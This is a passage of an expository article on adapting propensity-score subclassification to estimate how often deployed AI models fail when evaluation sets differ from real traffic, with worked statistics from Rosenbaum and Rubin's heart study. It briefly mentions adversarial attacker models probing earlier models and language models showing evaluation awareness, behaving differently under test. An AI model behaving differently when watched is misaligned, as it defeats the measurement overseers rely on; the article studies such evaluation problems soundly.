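# Propensity-score subclassification for estimating how often a deployed AI model fails, from evaluation sets that do not match real use

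## What is being estimated, and why evaluation sets mislead

Propensity-score subclassification is a statistical method for comparing two groups whose members differ in known ways. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin introduced it in the early 1980s for studies in which doctors chose which patients received a treatment, so treatment was not assigned at random. The propensity score is a patient's probability of receiving the treatment, given what the investigator knew beforehand, such as the patient's age and severity of illness. The investigator groups patients with similar scores into strata and compares treated with untreated patients within each stratum.

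People who test AI models face a similar problem. They run a model on a collection of prompts, called an evaluation set, and grade the responses. They often want to know how the model behaves on its traffic, meaning the prompts and conversations it receives in real use. The two collections differ, frequently on purpose, so the share of bad responses in one is a poor estimate of the share in the other. But testers usually know some features of each prompt before the model answers it, such as its language, topic or length. Statisticians call these features covariates. If strata built from covariates can make treated and untreated patients comparable, they might do the same for evaluation prompts and traffic.

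### The target

"The failure rate in use" sounds like a single number, but it only becomes one after the tester has pinned down several things. Let T be a stated body of traffic over a stated period, and let x be a user's message drawn from it, together with the conversation that came before. Let M be the model in a stated configuration and r its response. A fixed grader, which may be a person or another model, assigns g(x, r) = 1 if the response shows the harm or error in question and 0 otherwise. The target is then

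$$\theta_T = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}\;\mathbb{E}_{r \sim M(x)}\,[\,g(x,r)\,].$$

In words: pick a message at random from the traffic, let the model answer it, and ask how likely the grader is to label the answer a failure. (There are two averages because a model can answer the same message differently on different occasions.)

Changing any of these ingredients changes the failure rate being estimated. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about attack success rates, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that a judge counts as successful. It treats a measured rate as an estimate of a population quantity defined jointly by the distribution of prompts, the criteria for success and the testing conditions. Comparing two rates with different definitions is like comparing three-year survival under one drug with two-year survival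 under another, and a larger sample doesn't fix the mismatch.

The measured failure rate depends on who grades the responses and what the grader is shown. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, had a judge model score the same ChatGPT responses twice, once in isolation and once alongside a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. Adding the profile raised the share of conversations judged high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points. Human graders also disagree with one another. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians rating ChatGPT's responses in mental-health conversations agreed 71–77% of the time.

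*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) defines the failure rate by the label an expert would give, and corrects a judge model's cheaper labels for false alarms and misses. The definition above uses the fixed grader's labels instead. This separates grader error from the mismatch between evaluation prompts and real ones, because subclassification can correct only the mismatch.

The choice of traffic and period needs the same care. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, left out business accounts, API traffic, Temporary Chats and conversations with file attachments, so their rates apply only to the remaining ChatGPT traffic. They also found that misbehaviour rates often changed more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. The configuration tested can also differ from the one in use.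 OpenAI runs some of its safety tests with the product's outer safeguards switched off, so the resulting rates are for the model without the safeguards present in real use.

### Responses, conversations and users

The formula counts responses, but one could also count conversations or people, and the results can differ widely. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella scored 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, giving each conversation the score of its worst response. Roughly one conversation in five was high-risk, but between 51.6% and 61.7% of users, depending on the country, had received at least one high-risk response.

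OpenAI's mental-health figures show the same gap at much lower rates. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, against 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures count signs that users showed, which the model may have handled well, but a failure rate would also be higher when counted by user than by message.

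It is also hard to convert a rate from one unit to another, such as from conversations to users. If each health conversation had an independent one-in-five chance of containing a high-risk response, a user with twelve of them, about the average among the donors, would have a 93% chance of seeing at least one. The observed share of users is far lower, presumably because a minority of users hold many of the conversations, or because risk clusters by person. An evaluation set of single prompts doesn't show how either conversations or risk are distributed across users.

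Reweighting is most natural for individual responses, because the user's message and the earlier conversation are already fixed when the model answers. Whole conversations are harder to reweight because some of their features depend on the model's behavior. For example, a conversation's length depends partly on how the model behaved in the early turns, so length is not a proper covariate.

A failure rate also depends on which conversations are in the denominator. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose maker employs several of them. They found three conversations about self-injury in which the user received no crisis resources. Three is 3.75% of the 80 conversations in which clinicians confirmed a risk that Ash's safety classifier had missed, 0.38% of the 800 that a judge model had flagged, and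 0.015% of the 20,000. Only the last figure is a rate over real use, and it still counts only the failures that the audit found.

### How evaluation sets come to differ from traffic

Testers have limited budgets and want prompts on which something might go wrong, so they don't design a typical safety evaluation to look like ordinary use, which is mostly uneventful.

Experts write some evaluation prompts by hand. One benchmark that Stamatis and colleagues reran consists of 30 questions about suicide. Experts tend to name the danger outright in such questions, but real users often don't. One Ash user devised a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how close they felt to it, and later messages in that code did not trigger Ash's safety classifier.

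Other prompts are machine-generated. To test its voice model GPT-Live, OpenAI generated prompts from its own safety policies, aiming at policy boundaries and difficult cases, and converted the text into speech. These prompts cover situations that a sample of traffic might never contain, but they don't reflect how often those situations occur.

Adversarial prompts can mislead even more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which attacker models wrote prompts designed to get past earlier GPT models. Two of those earlier models refused less often than Astra. OpenAI says this result is expected and doesn't represent the earlier models' performance on real traffic.

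Perhaps the most misleading evaluation sets are those that look most like real traffic. Astra's card also reports scores on a test that OpenAI built from production conversations, choosing cases that its existing models handled badly. According to the card, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." Such a set can be badly skewed even if every prompt in it is real. Selecting on past failures adds another difficulty, because the covariates may not capture why an earlier model failed on a prompt.

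Evaluation sets can also be unrepresentative when nobody selected them for difficulty. According to *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025), benchmarks and public prompt collections over-represent the work of software developers. User feedback comes from real traffic, but users give it mostly when something has gone wrong. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed model whose estimated quality was 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction.

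A model's failure rate on an evaluation set can be far higher than its failure rate in real use. On more than 1,000 challenging mental-health conversations, OpenAI's automated graders found an earlier version of GPT-5 compliant with the desired behaviour only 27% of the time. This test measured how the model copes with hard cases, not how often they arise. If only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, then mishandling every one of them would amount to one message in ten thousand.

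An evaluation set can also understate how often a model fails. Every model that Stamatis and colleagues tried scored near 100% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of unambiguously unsafe requests. A near-zero failure rate on these requests is weak evidence about how often a model fails on indirect ones.

### The same model with two failure rates

A small calculation isolates the effect of the prompt mix. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that questions about symptoms or existing conditions drew high-risk ratings in 33–48% of cases, against 8–12% for general health information. The calculation uses round numbers inside those ranges, 40% and 10%, and assumes there are no other kinds of question. The shares of each kind given below are invented.

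| Kind of question | Failure rate | Share of evaluation set | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and conditions | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| General information | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **34%** | **19%** |

The evaluation set gives 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. Traffic gives 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%. The model has not changed, and neither has the grader. In general, if the first kind of question makes up a share $w_E$ of the evaluation set and $w_T$ of traffic, and the two kinds have failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the gap is

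$$\theta_E - \theta_T = (w_E - w_T)(p_1 - p_2),$$

which here is 0.5 × 30 points = 15 points. The gap vanishes if the shares match, and also if the two kinds of question are equally risky. So a covariate can only cause trouble when it both differs between the two collections and predicts failure.

The table also shows how to correct the estimate. A tester who takes the failure rate for each kind of question from the evaluation set, and the share of each kind from traffic, can compute the 19% without grading any responses from traffic. This works only if the 40% and 10% failure rates also hold in traffic. If people who ask about symptoms in real life phrase their questions differently from the evaluation prompts, and the phrasing affects the answer, the corrected figure is wrong too. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example from outside language models,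 with a classifier that predicts which customers will leave. Reweighting estimated the classifier's performance accurately when the mix of customers had changed, but did worse than the baseline when a fault in joining data tables had corrupted the recorded features.

The mix of questions alone can change which model scores higher on a benchmark. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) scored 15 open models on English questions sampled in four ways. Qwen3-Next-80B beat its smaller relative Qwen3-30B under three of them, including random sampling, where it led by 0.734 to 0.726. But the smaller model led by 0.744 to 0.727 under the mix named for Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

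### Why not simply run the model on traffic?

A developer with access to its own logs can often take real conversations, have a new model write the next response, and grade the result, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI. This removes most of the mismatch with real use, so reweighting an evaluation set instead would be less direct and give a worse estimate. Reweighting is useful when something prevents the developer from testing on real conversations this way.

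The most common obstacle is access to representative production data, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge only AI developers hold. An outside auditor may get only summaries, and what the auditor can do then depends on their form. A table of counts for every combination of language, topic and length carries as much information about those three covariates as the individual records would. Three separate tables, one per covariate, carry much less because they don't show whether the long prompts are also the medical ones.

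Grading is another. In the Ash audit, clinicians working blind reviewed a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations. If experts have already graded a large evaluation set, reusing their labels may be the only affordable way to learn anything about kinds of prompt that would rarely appear in a random sample of a few hundred.

Testers also cannot faithfully rerun some conversations. A model working as an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, repositories and network services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm the tester hopes to forecast. An evaluation set comes with its own test environment, so the tester can at least observe failures there and ask how common such tasks are in real use.

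Privacy rules can also prevent any reuse of some conversations. Williams and colleagues used only conversations whose owners allow their data to improve OpenAI's models. Failures also occur in the rest of the traffic, which replay cannot cover. Reweighting can cover it if the rules permit counting those conversations by broad type without feeding their text to a new model.

No published study appears to use propensity strata to estimate how often a deployed language model fails. Researchers have reweighted evaluations by strata of prompt difficulty, as in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), and have used propensity scores to check comparisons between differently worded queries, as in *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026). *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes causal methods in general as underrepresented in the field, and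 it recommends evaluation techniques other than propensity-score subclassification. The nearest precedent is in cosmology, where *Stratified Learning* (Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues, 2021) used propensity strata to apply what was learned from labelled astronomical objects to unlabelled ones.

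## How subclassification on the propensity score balances covariates

The previous section corrected a failure rate by splitting health questions into two kinds and averaging the kinds in the proportions of real traffic. This is a simple case of subclassification, also called stratification, which William Cochran studied in 1968, well before anyone had defined a propensity score. One of his examples, which Rosenbaum and Rubin (1984) retell in *Reducing Bias in Observational Studies Using Subclassification on the Propensity Score*, compares the death rates of cigarette smokers, cigar and pipe smokers, and non-smokers. Older people die at higher rates, so if pipe smokers are older on average than cigarette smokers, the raw figures make pipes look more dangerous than they are. Cochran therefore compared the death rates of people in the same age band.

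### Five strata of one covariate

People in the same age band still differ somewhat in age, so part of the difference in death rates still comes from age and not from smoking. Cochran observed that five strata remove at least 90% of this kind of bias for many continuous distributions, a result that Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) rely on in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*.

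A simple case gives almost the same number. Rescale age so that it has mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that it follows a normal distribution in both groups, except that one group is older by a small amount δ. Suppose also that the death rate rises in a straight line with age. The raw comparison is then off by an amount proportional to δ. Now cut the range of ages into S strata with equal numbers of people, and let $v_s$ be the variance of age inside stratum s. Within that stratum the average ages of the two groups differ by only about $\delta v_s$, so the share of the bias that the strata remove is roughly

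$$1-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} v_s .$$

The share of the initial bias removed is then 64% for two strata, 79% for three, 86% for four, 90% for five and 92% for six. A sixth stratum removes only about two percentage points more, so five is a sensible number if the initial bias is modest. If the initial bias is very large, the remaining 10% may still matter.

The technique runs into trouble when there are many covariates. Even if each of P covariates has only two categories, crossing them all produces $2^P$ strata, so ten covariates give 1,024. Rosenbaum and Rubin's example is a study of 1,515 heart patients. Ten covariates would leave one or two patients per stratum on average, and many strata would have nobody to compare. The study recorded 74 covariates, which would produce $2^{74}$ strata, or about 19 billion trillion.

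### One score in place of many covariates

Rosenbaum and Rubin's solution was to stratify on the propensity score, a single number computed from all the covariates. Let Z = 1 if a patient receives the treatment and Z = 0 if not, and let X be the list of covariates, all measured before anyone chose a treatment. In this notation the score is

$$e(x) = P(Z=1 \mid X=x).$$

Suppose 30% of elderly patients with mild heart disease have surgery, and so do 30% of younger patients with severe disease. All these patients have a propensity score of 0.3, despite differing in age and severity. If a stratum contains 100 of the elderly patients and 200 of the younger ones, then on average 30 of the elderly and 60 of the younger patients have surgery, while 70 and 140 do not. The elderly make up a third of both the surgical and non-surgical groups, so the two groups have the same mix of age and severity.

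This works for any number of covariates with any distribution. In symbols, the covariates are independent of treatment given the score:

$$X \perp Z \mid e(X).$$

The proof takes a few lines. Because Z has only two values, it is enough to show that once we know a patient's score, learning the rest of X doesn't change the probability of treatment. If we know all of X, that probability is

$$P(Z=1 \mid X, e(X)) = P(Z=1 \mid X) = e(X),$$

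since the score is itself computed from X. If we know only the score, we average over all the patients who share it:

$$P(Z=1 \mid e(X)) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(Z=1\mid X)\,\big|\,e(X)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[e(X)\mid e(X)\big] = e(X).$$

The two probabilities are equal, which proves the claim.

The proof holds no matter how doctors choose treatments. A surgical patient and a drug patient with the same score may have little in common, but the groups they come from are alike on average. In any real stratum, chance leaves some differences between the groups, just as a coin flip can put more men than women into one arm of a randomized trial.

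### Why no coarser score will do

Other functions of the covariates also have this property. Rosenbaum and Rubin call any function b(x) a balancing score if X is independent of Z given b(X). The full list of covariates is trivially a balancing score, because patients with identical covariates are already balanced. It is also the finest one, so stratifying on it produces the 19 billion trillion strata again.

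The propensity score is the coarsest balancing score, which means it merges as many kinds of patient as possible without losing balance. A function b(x) is a balancing score if and only if the propensity score e(x) can be computed from it, so that e(x) = f(b(x)) for some function f. To see why, suppose two kinds of patient have the same value of b but different propensity scores. Then treated patients with that value of b come disproportionately from the kind with the higher propensity score, so the covariates are out of balance.

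An investigator can therefore stratify on both the propensity score and a covariate such as sex. The pair is finer than the score alone, so the other covariates should still balance within each combination of score and sex, and the investigator can estimate the effect of treatment separately for men and women.

The coarsest-score result also shows why imbalance remains in practice, when a stratum covers a range of scores. For example, a stratum might run from 0.2 to 0.4, with 100 patients at each end. On average, 20 patients at the lower end would have surgery and 80 would receive the drug, compared with 40 and 60 at the upper end. Patients from the lower end would then make up 33% of the stratum's surgical group but 57% of its drug group. Any covariate that differs between the two ends, such as severity of disease, would therefore still be out of balance.

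Rosenbaum and Rubin (1981) put a limit on this imbalance in a technical report with the same title as their 1983 paper. If an approximate score is always within ε of the true one, then among patients who share an approximate score, the joint probability of a treatment and a set of covariates differs by at most 2ε from what independence would give. In the example, giving everyone a score of 0.3 makes ε = 0.1. The probability of being both surgical and from the lower end is 20/200 = 0.10, and independence would give 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The gap of 0.05 is within the limit of 0.2.

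The 1983 paper also connects this to Cochran's figure. Suppose that, among patients with a given score, the average value of every covariate is a linear function of the same transformation of the score. Then stratifying on the score reduces the initial difference between the groups by the same percentage for every covariate. If five strata remove 90% of the difference in the transformed score, they also remove 90% of the difference in age, blood pressure and every other covariate. Real covariates won't satisfy the condition exactly, so investigators have to check each one.

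### From balanced covariates to a treatment effect

Estimating a treatment's effect requires data on outcomes as well as covariates. It also requires an assumption that we cannot establish by calculation.

Imagine that each patient has two potential outcomes, $Y_1$ with surgery and $Y_0$ with drugs. The average treatment effect is $\mathbb{E}[Y_1]-\mathbb{E}[Y_0]$. We only ever see one of the two outcomes for each patient, so Rosenbaum and Rubin describe the estimation of causal effects as, in a sense, a problem of missing data. (This setup already assumes that one patient's outcome doesn't depend on another's treatment, as it might if patients compete for scarce resources.)

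Treatment assignment is strongly ignorable given X if two conditions hold:

$$(Y_1,Y_0)\perp Z \mid X \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0<P(Z=1\mid X=x)<1 \;\text{ for all } x.$$

The independence condition means that among patients with the same covariates, those who get surgery are no more likely than the others to be people who would do well (or badly) anyway. The inequality means that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. If some kind of patient never had surgery, there would be no surgical outcomes for that kind. Rubin (1977) similarly said that adjusting for a single covariate needs either substantial overlap between the groups or strong prior information. The 1981 report defined strong ignorability by independence alone, and the 1983 paper added the inequality.

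If strong ignorability holds given the full list of covariates, it also holds given the propensity score alone. The argument is nearly the same as before. For patients with given potential outcomes and a given score,

$$P(Z=1\mid Y_1,Y_0,e(X)) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(Z=1\mid Y_1,Y_0,X)\,\big|\,Y_1,Y_0,e(X)\big] .$$

By assumption, we can drop the potential outcomes from the inner probability, which leaves e(X). The right-hand side is then the average of e(X) among patients who all have the same e(X), so it equals e(X). Once we know e(X), the potential outcomes therefore give no further information about who was treated. The inequality also holds given e(X), because an average of numbers strictly between 0 and 1 is strictly between 0 and 1.

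Therefore, at any value of the score, the difference between the average outcomes of treated and untreated patients is an unbiased estimate of the average effect for patients with that score. Averaging these differences over the distribution of scores in the whole population gives the average treatment effect.

Balance on the observed covariates follows from the definition of the propensity score, but strong ignorability is a claim about how doctors chose treatments. In a randomized trial it holds by design, because the investigator knows everything that determined the assignment. In an observational study it may be false, and the data cannot show whether it is, because testing it would require both potential outcomes for the same patients.

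For example, suppose surgeons turn away patients who look frail, and nobody writes frailty down. Within each stratum the recorded covariates could match perfectly while the drug group still contains more frail people. Surgery would then look better than it is. Stratifying does remove the part of the difference in frailty that age and the other recorded covariates account for, but the rest stays. Rosenbaum and Rubin warned in 1981 that balance on observed covariates does not imply balance on unobserved ones. (When the method is applied to evaluation prompts, the corresponding danger is a hidden difference between those prompts and traffic.)

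### Surgery and drugs for coronary artery disease

Rosenbaum and Rubin tried the method on patients with coronary artery disease, some of whom had received bypass surgery (Z = 1) and others drug therapy (Z = 0). The 74 covariates were clinical, demographic and haemodynamic (measurements of blood flow and pressure). The study appears in the 1981 report and the 1983 paper, and their 1984 paper is devoted to it.

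Nobody knew the true propensity scores, so the first job was to estimate them. Rosenbaum and Rubin used a logit model, which in its simplest form treats the log-odds of surgery as a weighted sum of the covariates:

$$\log\frac{e(x)}{1-e(x)} = \beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_kx_k .$$

A stepwise procedure selected which covariates and interactions to include. An interaction is a term that lets the influence of one covariate depend on another. All the patients were then ranked by estimated score and divided into five strata of 303. The 1983 paper gives the number of surgical patients in each stratum, and subtracting that from 303 gives the number of drug patients.

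| Stratum | Surgical patients | Drug patients | Share who had surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 234 | 69 | 77% |
| Second | 164 | 139 | 54% |
| Third | 98 | 205 | 32% |
| Fourth | 68 | 235 | 22% |
| Lowest scores | 26 | 277 | 9% |
| **All** | **590** | **925** | **39%** |

The two groups were very different to begin with. The top stratum holds 40% of the surgical patients but only 7% of the drug patients.

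To measure balance, Rosenbaum and Rubin computed an F statistic for each covariate. Before stratification, this is the squared difference between the surgical and drug averages, divided by the squared standard error of that difference. If surgery had been assigned at random, the statistic would exceed about 3.84 for one covariate in twenty. After stratification, they computed two F statistics per covariate. One measures the overall difference between surgical and drug patients across the five strata. The other, the interaction, measures whether that difference varies between strata, which would reveal imbalances that cancel out overall.

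| F statistics for the 74 covariates | Minimum | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before stratification | 4.0 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 16.8 | 51.8 |
| After: overall difference | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| After: interaction | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

Before stratification, all 74 covariates had values above 3.84. Afterwards none did, although random assignment would have left about four above that level by chance. The 1981 report lists each covariate by number rather than name. The most unbalanced covariate fell from 51.8 to 0.4, while the one with the highest value after stratification had fallen only from 13.0 to 3.6. The interaction is useful because it can reveal differences within strata that the overall difference misses. Another covariate had a negligible overall difference of 0.1 but an interaction of 2.9, the largest of all, so surgical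 and drug patients probably still differed on it in some strata.

Rosenbaum and Rubin concluded that the strata were better balanced than if treatments had been assigned at random within them. The evidence is strongest for the overall differences, whose median was 0.2, less than half the roughly 0.45 expected under random assignment. The interactions were close to what random assignment would produce.

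It may seem odd that a statistical adjustment could beat a lottery. The reason is that an *estimated* score also picks up accidental differences. Suppose a coin flip decides the treatment of 100 men and 100 women, and by luck 56 men and 44 women get surgery. Everyone's true score is 0.5, so stratifying on the true score puts everyone together and leaves the imbalance in place. The estimated scores are 0.56 for men and 0.44 for women. Stratifying on those separates the sexes, and the imbalance disappears. Rosenbaum and Rubin prove that this kind of exact balance in the sample holds whenever the covariates take few enough values that the investigator can estimate each score by a simple proportion. (The unmeasured covariates get no such help. A lottery balances those on average, and an estimated score does not.)

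With 74 covariates, the investigator can't use simple proportions and has to estimate the score with a model such as the logit. A simulation in the 1983 paper suggests that estimating the score loses little. It tested a related method that matches each treated unit to an untreated one with a similar score. With 50 treated units, 150 untreated candidates, and an initial difference of one standard deviation, matching on the estimated score removed 83% of the bias and matching on the true score removed 84%. But the model in that simulation had the right form, which an investigator with real data can't count on.

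### When a covariate stays out of balance

If the propensity-score model has the wrong form, the strata may fail to balance the covariates. In *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*, Rubin (2008) therefore treats the estimated score as provisional. The investigator fits a model, forms the strata, checks whether every covariate is balanced within them, and re-estimates the score if any are not. Rubin admits that this can be tricky with many covariates and that good guidance was still being developed.

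The theory suggests how to change the model. If a covariate is missing, it can be added. If it is already included, its effect on the log-odds of treatment may be nonlinear. For example, when a covariate is normally distributed with the same variance in both groups, the log-odds are linear in that covariate. If the variances differ, the log-odds also contain its square, and a model without that term gives the wrong scores.

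Rosenbaum and Rubin give an example from the observational half of the Salk polio vaccine trial. Parents who volunteered their second-graders for vaccination had more education than the parents of the control children, and their education also varied less. When the untreated group is much more spread out, people at both extremes tend to be untreated, so the true propensity score rises with education and then falls. A linear term can only rise or only fall, so it would give people at one extreme scores that are much too high. Comparing averages within strata might not reveal the mistake, because errors at the two ends can offset each other, so it helps to compare the spread of each covariate as well.

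Once the strata are acceptable, estimating the effect is simple. Let $\bar Y_{1s}$ and $\bar Y_{0s}$ be the average outcomes of surgical and drug patients in stratum s, which contains $n_s$ of the N patients. The estimate is

$$\hat\tau=\sum_{s}\frac{n_s}{N}\left(\bar Y_{1s}-\bar Y_{0s}\right).$$

Statisticians call this direct adjustment. In the heart study, each stratum has 303 of the 1,515 patients, so each gets a weight of one fifth. The 26 surgical patients in the lowest stratum are 4% of everyone who had surgery, but they get 20% of the weight in the adjusted surgical average. If a few of them had unusual results, the estimate would move noticeably. Balance doesn't prevent this, because it reduces bias but doesn't add data to a stratum.

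In 1984, Rosenbaum and Rubin estimated the effects of surgery and drugs from the five strata by direct adjustment. They then applied the same strata within subpopulations of patients and used statistical models there to adjust further.

### Building the strata without looking at outcomes

No step before direct adjustment uses the outcomes. The propensity score and the balance checks depend only on the covariates and the treatment. In *Propensity scores in the design of observational studies for causal effects*, Rosenbaum and Rubin (2023) define design as everything an investigator does before examining any outcome.

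To build strata, an investigator must decide which covariates to include, which squares and interactions to add, how many strata to form and when the balance is good enough. Several combinations of these choices may be defensible, and they can give different estimates. Rubin noted in 1977 that results may be sensitive to how coarse the groups are. An investigator who can see the estimate while making these choices may keep revising them until the estimate looks right, perhaps without meaning to.

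Randomized experiments avoid this problem because the investigator assigns treatments before any outcomes exist. Rubin points out that investigators who stick to a proper protocol cannot tilt the result in the treatment's favour. An observational study can copy this feature if the investigator sets the outcomes aside until the strata are final. The investigator can then revise the score repeatedly without steering the estimate toward a preferred answer, because each revision aims at better balance and the investigator doesn't know which way it will move the estimate. Rubin also wants the balance documented before the design phase ends, so that a critic can judge the strata without reference to the result.

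The same strata also work for every outcome, so an investigator can use one set to study survival, chest pain and ability to work. A score built to predict one particular outcome would not allow this.

A drawback of ignoring the outcomes is that the score reflects how covariates differ between the groups but not whether they predict the outcome, so it may balance covariates whose imbalance would not bias the estimate. Rubin (2001) argues that reducing bias typically matters more than reducing variance in observational studies, and he accepts that the score is not meant to make estimates more precise. For matched pairs, he recommends using the score together with a few covariates known to be important for the outcome, which can often increase precision. An investigator can choose these covariates from earlier research or expert knowledge, without looking at the study's own outcome data.

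## Carrying the method over to evaluation sets and traffic

To use Rosenbaum and Rubin's method on prompts, a tester replaces treatment by membership. The tester pools the evaluation set with a random sample of prompts from traffic, and sets S = 1 for evaluation prompts and S = 0 for traffic. (S no longer stands for the number of strata.) As before, X is the list of covariates. Y is the grader's label, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester knows X for every prompt in the pool but has grades only for the evaluation prompts. The propensity score becomes

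$$e(x) = P(S=1 \mid X=x),$$

which is how Autenrieth and colleagues defined it for their astronomical objects.

The goal also differs. The heart study estimated the difference between two average outcomes, and it had known outcomes for patients on each treatment. The tester wants to estimate a single average, the failure rate in traffic $\theta_T = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=0]$, and nobody has graded any responses from that traffic.

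### The three assumptions

Grades from the evaluation set are informative about traffic only under some assumptions. One is that prompts with the same covariates are equally likely to produce a failure whichever collection they come from:

$$Y \perp S \mid X.$$

This independence fails if there is a difference the covariates don't capture, such as experts naming dangers more openly than users do. Work on medical trials, such as *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018), often uses a weaker condition, that average outcomes match given the covariates. For failure rates the two conditions are equivalent, because a grade is either 0 or 1 and its average determines its whole distribution.

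The method also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of prompt in traffic has some chance of appearing in the evaluation set:

$$e(x)>0 \;\text{ for every } x \text{ that occurs in traffic.}$$

Strong ignorability also required e(x) < 1, but here the tester needs only the lower bound, e(x) > 0. If hired attackers write a kind of prompt that no user ever sends, its score is 1 and the tester can drop it.

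Finally, the test has to reproduce the conditions of real use. Let $Y^E$ be the grade that a prompt would get in the evaluation and $Y^T$ the grade it would get in traffic. Then for every prompt q,

$$P(Y^E=1\mid q)=P(Y^T=1\mid q).$$

This requires the same model, settings (including any tools and outer safeguards) and grader for both the evaluation set and the traffic. It also requires that the test not influence the model's answer. Rosenbaum and Rubin wanted to measure the difference between a patient's two potential outcomes. $Y^E$ and $Y^T$ resemble those outcomes, but the tester needs their difference to be zero.

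That assumption is safe in astronomy, where a supernova stays the same whether or not anyone has labelled it, but less safe for people. In *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial*, Dahabreh, Haneuse and colleagues (2019) call it perhaps their most consequential causal assumption, since patients may behave differently when they know that researchers are watching. Language models can also show evaluation awareness, which a later section discusses.

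Keeping this assumption separate from independence helps because the remedies differ. A tester who suspects a hidden difference can try to record more covariates, but no covariate will correct the results of a test run with the safeguards switched off.

Recording more covariates makes hidden differences less likely, but it also divides traffic into more kinds of prompt, all of which the evaluation set has to cover. Similarly, Hedges (2013) says in *Recommendations for Practice* that a longer list of covariates in school experiments would make the key assumption more believable but coverage of the population worse.

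Testers with several evaluation sets are in a better position. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and robust methods for causally interpretable meta-analysis*, study the equivalent case of several trials and show that the trials only need to cover the target population jointly. A trial of mild hypertension and one of severe hypertension can together support an estimate for both kinds of patient. If each trial is comparable to the target population given the covariates, the trials must also be comparable to one another, and analysts can check in the data whether they are.

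For prompts, this means two evaluation sets should have the same failure rate on any kind of prompt they share. If the rates clearly differ, the covariates omit something that affects failure. Similar rates are weaker evidence that the covariates are sufficient, because experts may have written both sets and given them a feature that traffic lacks.

### Deriving the failure rate in traffic

Under these assumptions, the failure rate in traffic follows in two steps:

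$$\begin{aligned}\theta_T &= \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,S=0]\,\big|\,S=0\big]\\ &= \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,S=1]\,\big|\,S=0\big].\end{aligned}$$

The first line averages the failure rate for each kind of prompt in traffic over the kinds that traffic contains, which is true by definition. The second line replaces those unobserved failure rates with those from the evaluation set. Independence and identical testing conditions make the two sets of rates equal, and overlap guarantees that the evaluation set has a rate for every kind of prompt. The tester can now estimate everything in the formula.

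The score can take the place of X here. The previous section's proof for potential outcomes also works for Y, so Y is independent of S given e(X). Now divide the prompts into J strata by score. Let $\pi_j$ be the share of traffic in stratum j and $p_j$ the failure rate of the evaluation prompts in that stratum. Then

$$\theta_T \approx \sum_{j=1}^{J} \pi_j\, p_j .$$

The result is approximate because some imbalance remains inside each stratum. If $p_j^T$ is the true failure rate of traffic in stratum j, the estimate's error is exactly $\sum_j \pi_j (p_j - p_j^T)$. An error in $p_j$ therefore counts ten times as much in a stratum with 50% of the traffic as in one with 5%.

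The weights differ from those in the heart study, which used each stratum's share of all 1,515 patients. Using each stratum's share of the combined sample here would give the failure rate for a mix of evaluation prompts and traffic, in proportions that depend only on how many of each the tester collected.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes a simpler correction of the same type. Benchmarks such as MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, would come with a score that weights each subject by how often it comes up in a given kind of use. This is the formula above with subjects as the strata. Strata built from a propensity score can account for length, language and format as well as subject.

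The formula's estimate applies to the traffic the tester sampled. To predict future failures, the tester must also assume that users will keep sending the same mix of prompts. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that what users write may depend on the model's responses, the interface and the surrounding workflow, so past conversations alone cannot establish what people will send next. For example, a new model that is better at programming may attract more programmers.

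### The score as a density ratio

A prompt's propensity score depends partly on how many prompts of each sort the tester put in the pool, whereas a patient's score in the heart study reflects how doctors made decisions.

Let the pool contain $n_E$ evaluation prompts and $n_T$ traffic prompts, and let $f_E(x)$ and $f_T(x)$ be the densities of the covariates in the two collections (for covariates with a few categories, simply the share of prompts of kind x). By Bayes' rule,

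$$e(x)=\frac{n_E f_E(x)}{n_E f_E(x)+n_T f_T(x)},
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\frac{e(x)}{1-e(x)}=\frac{n_E}{n_T}\cdot\frac{f_E(x)}{f_T(x)} .$$

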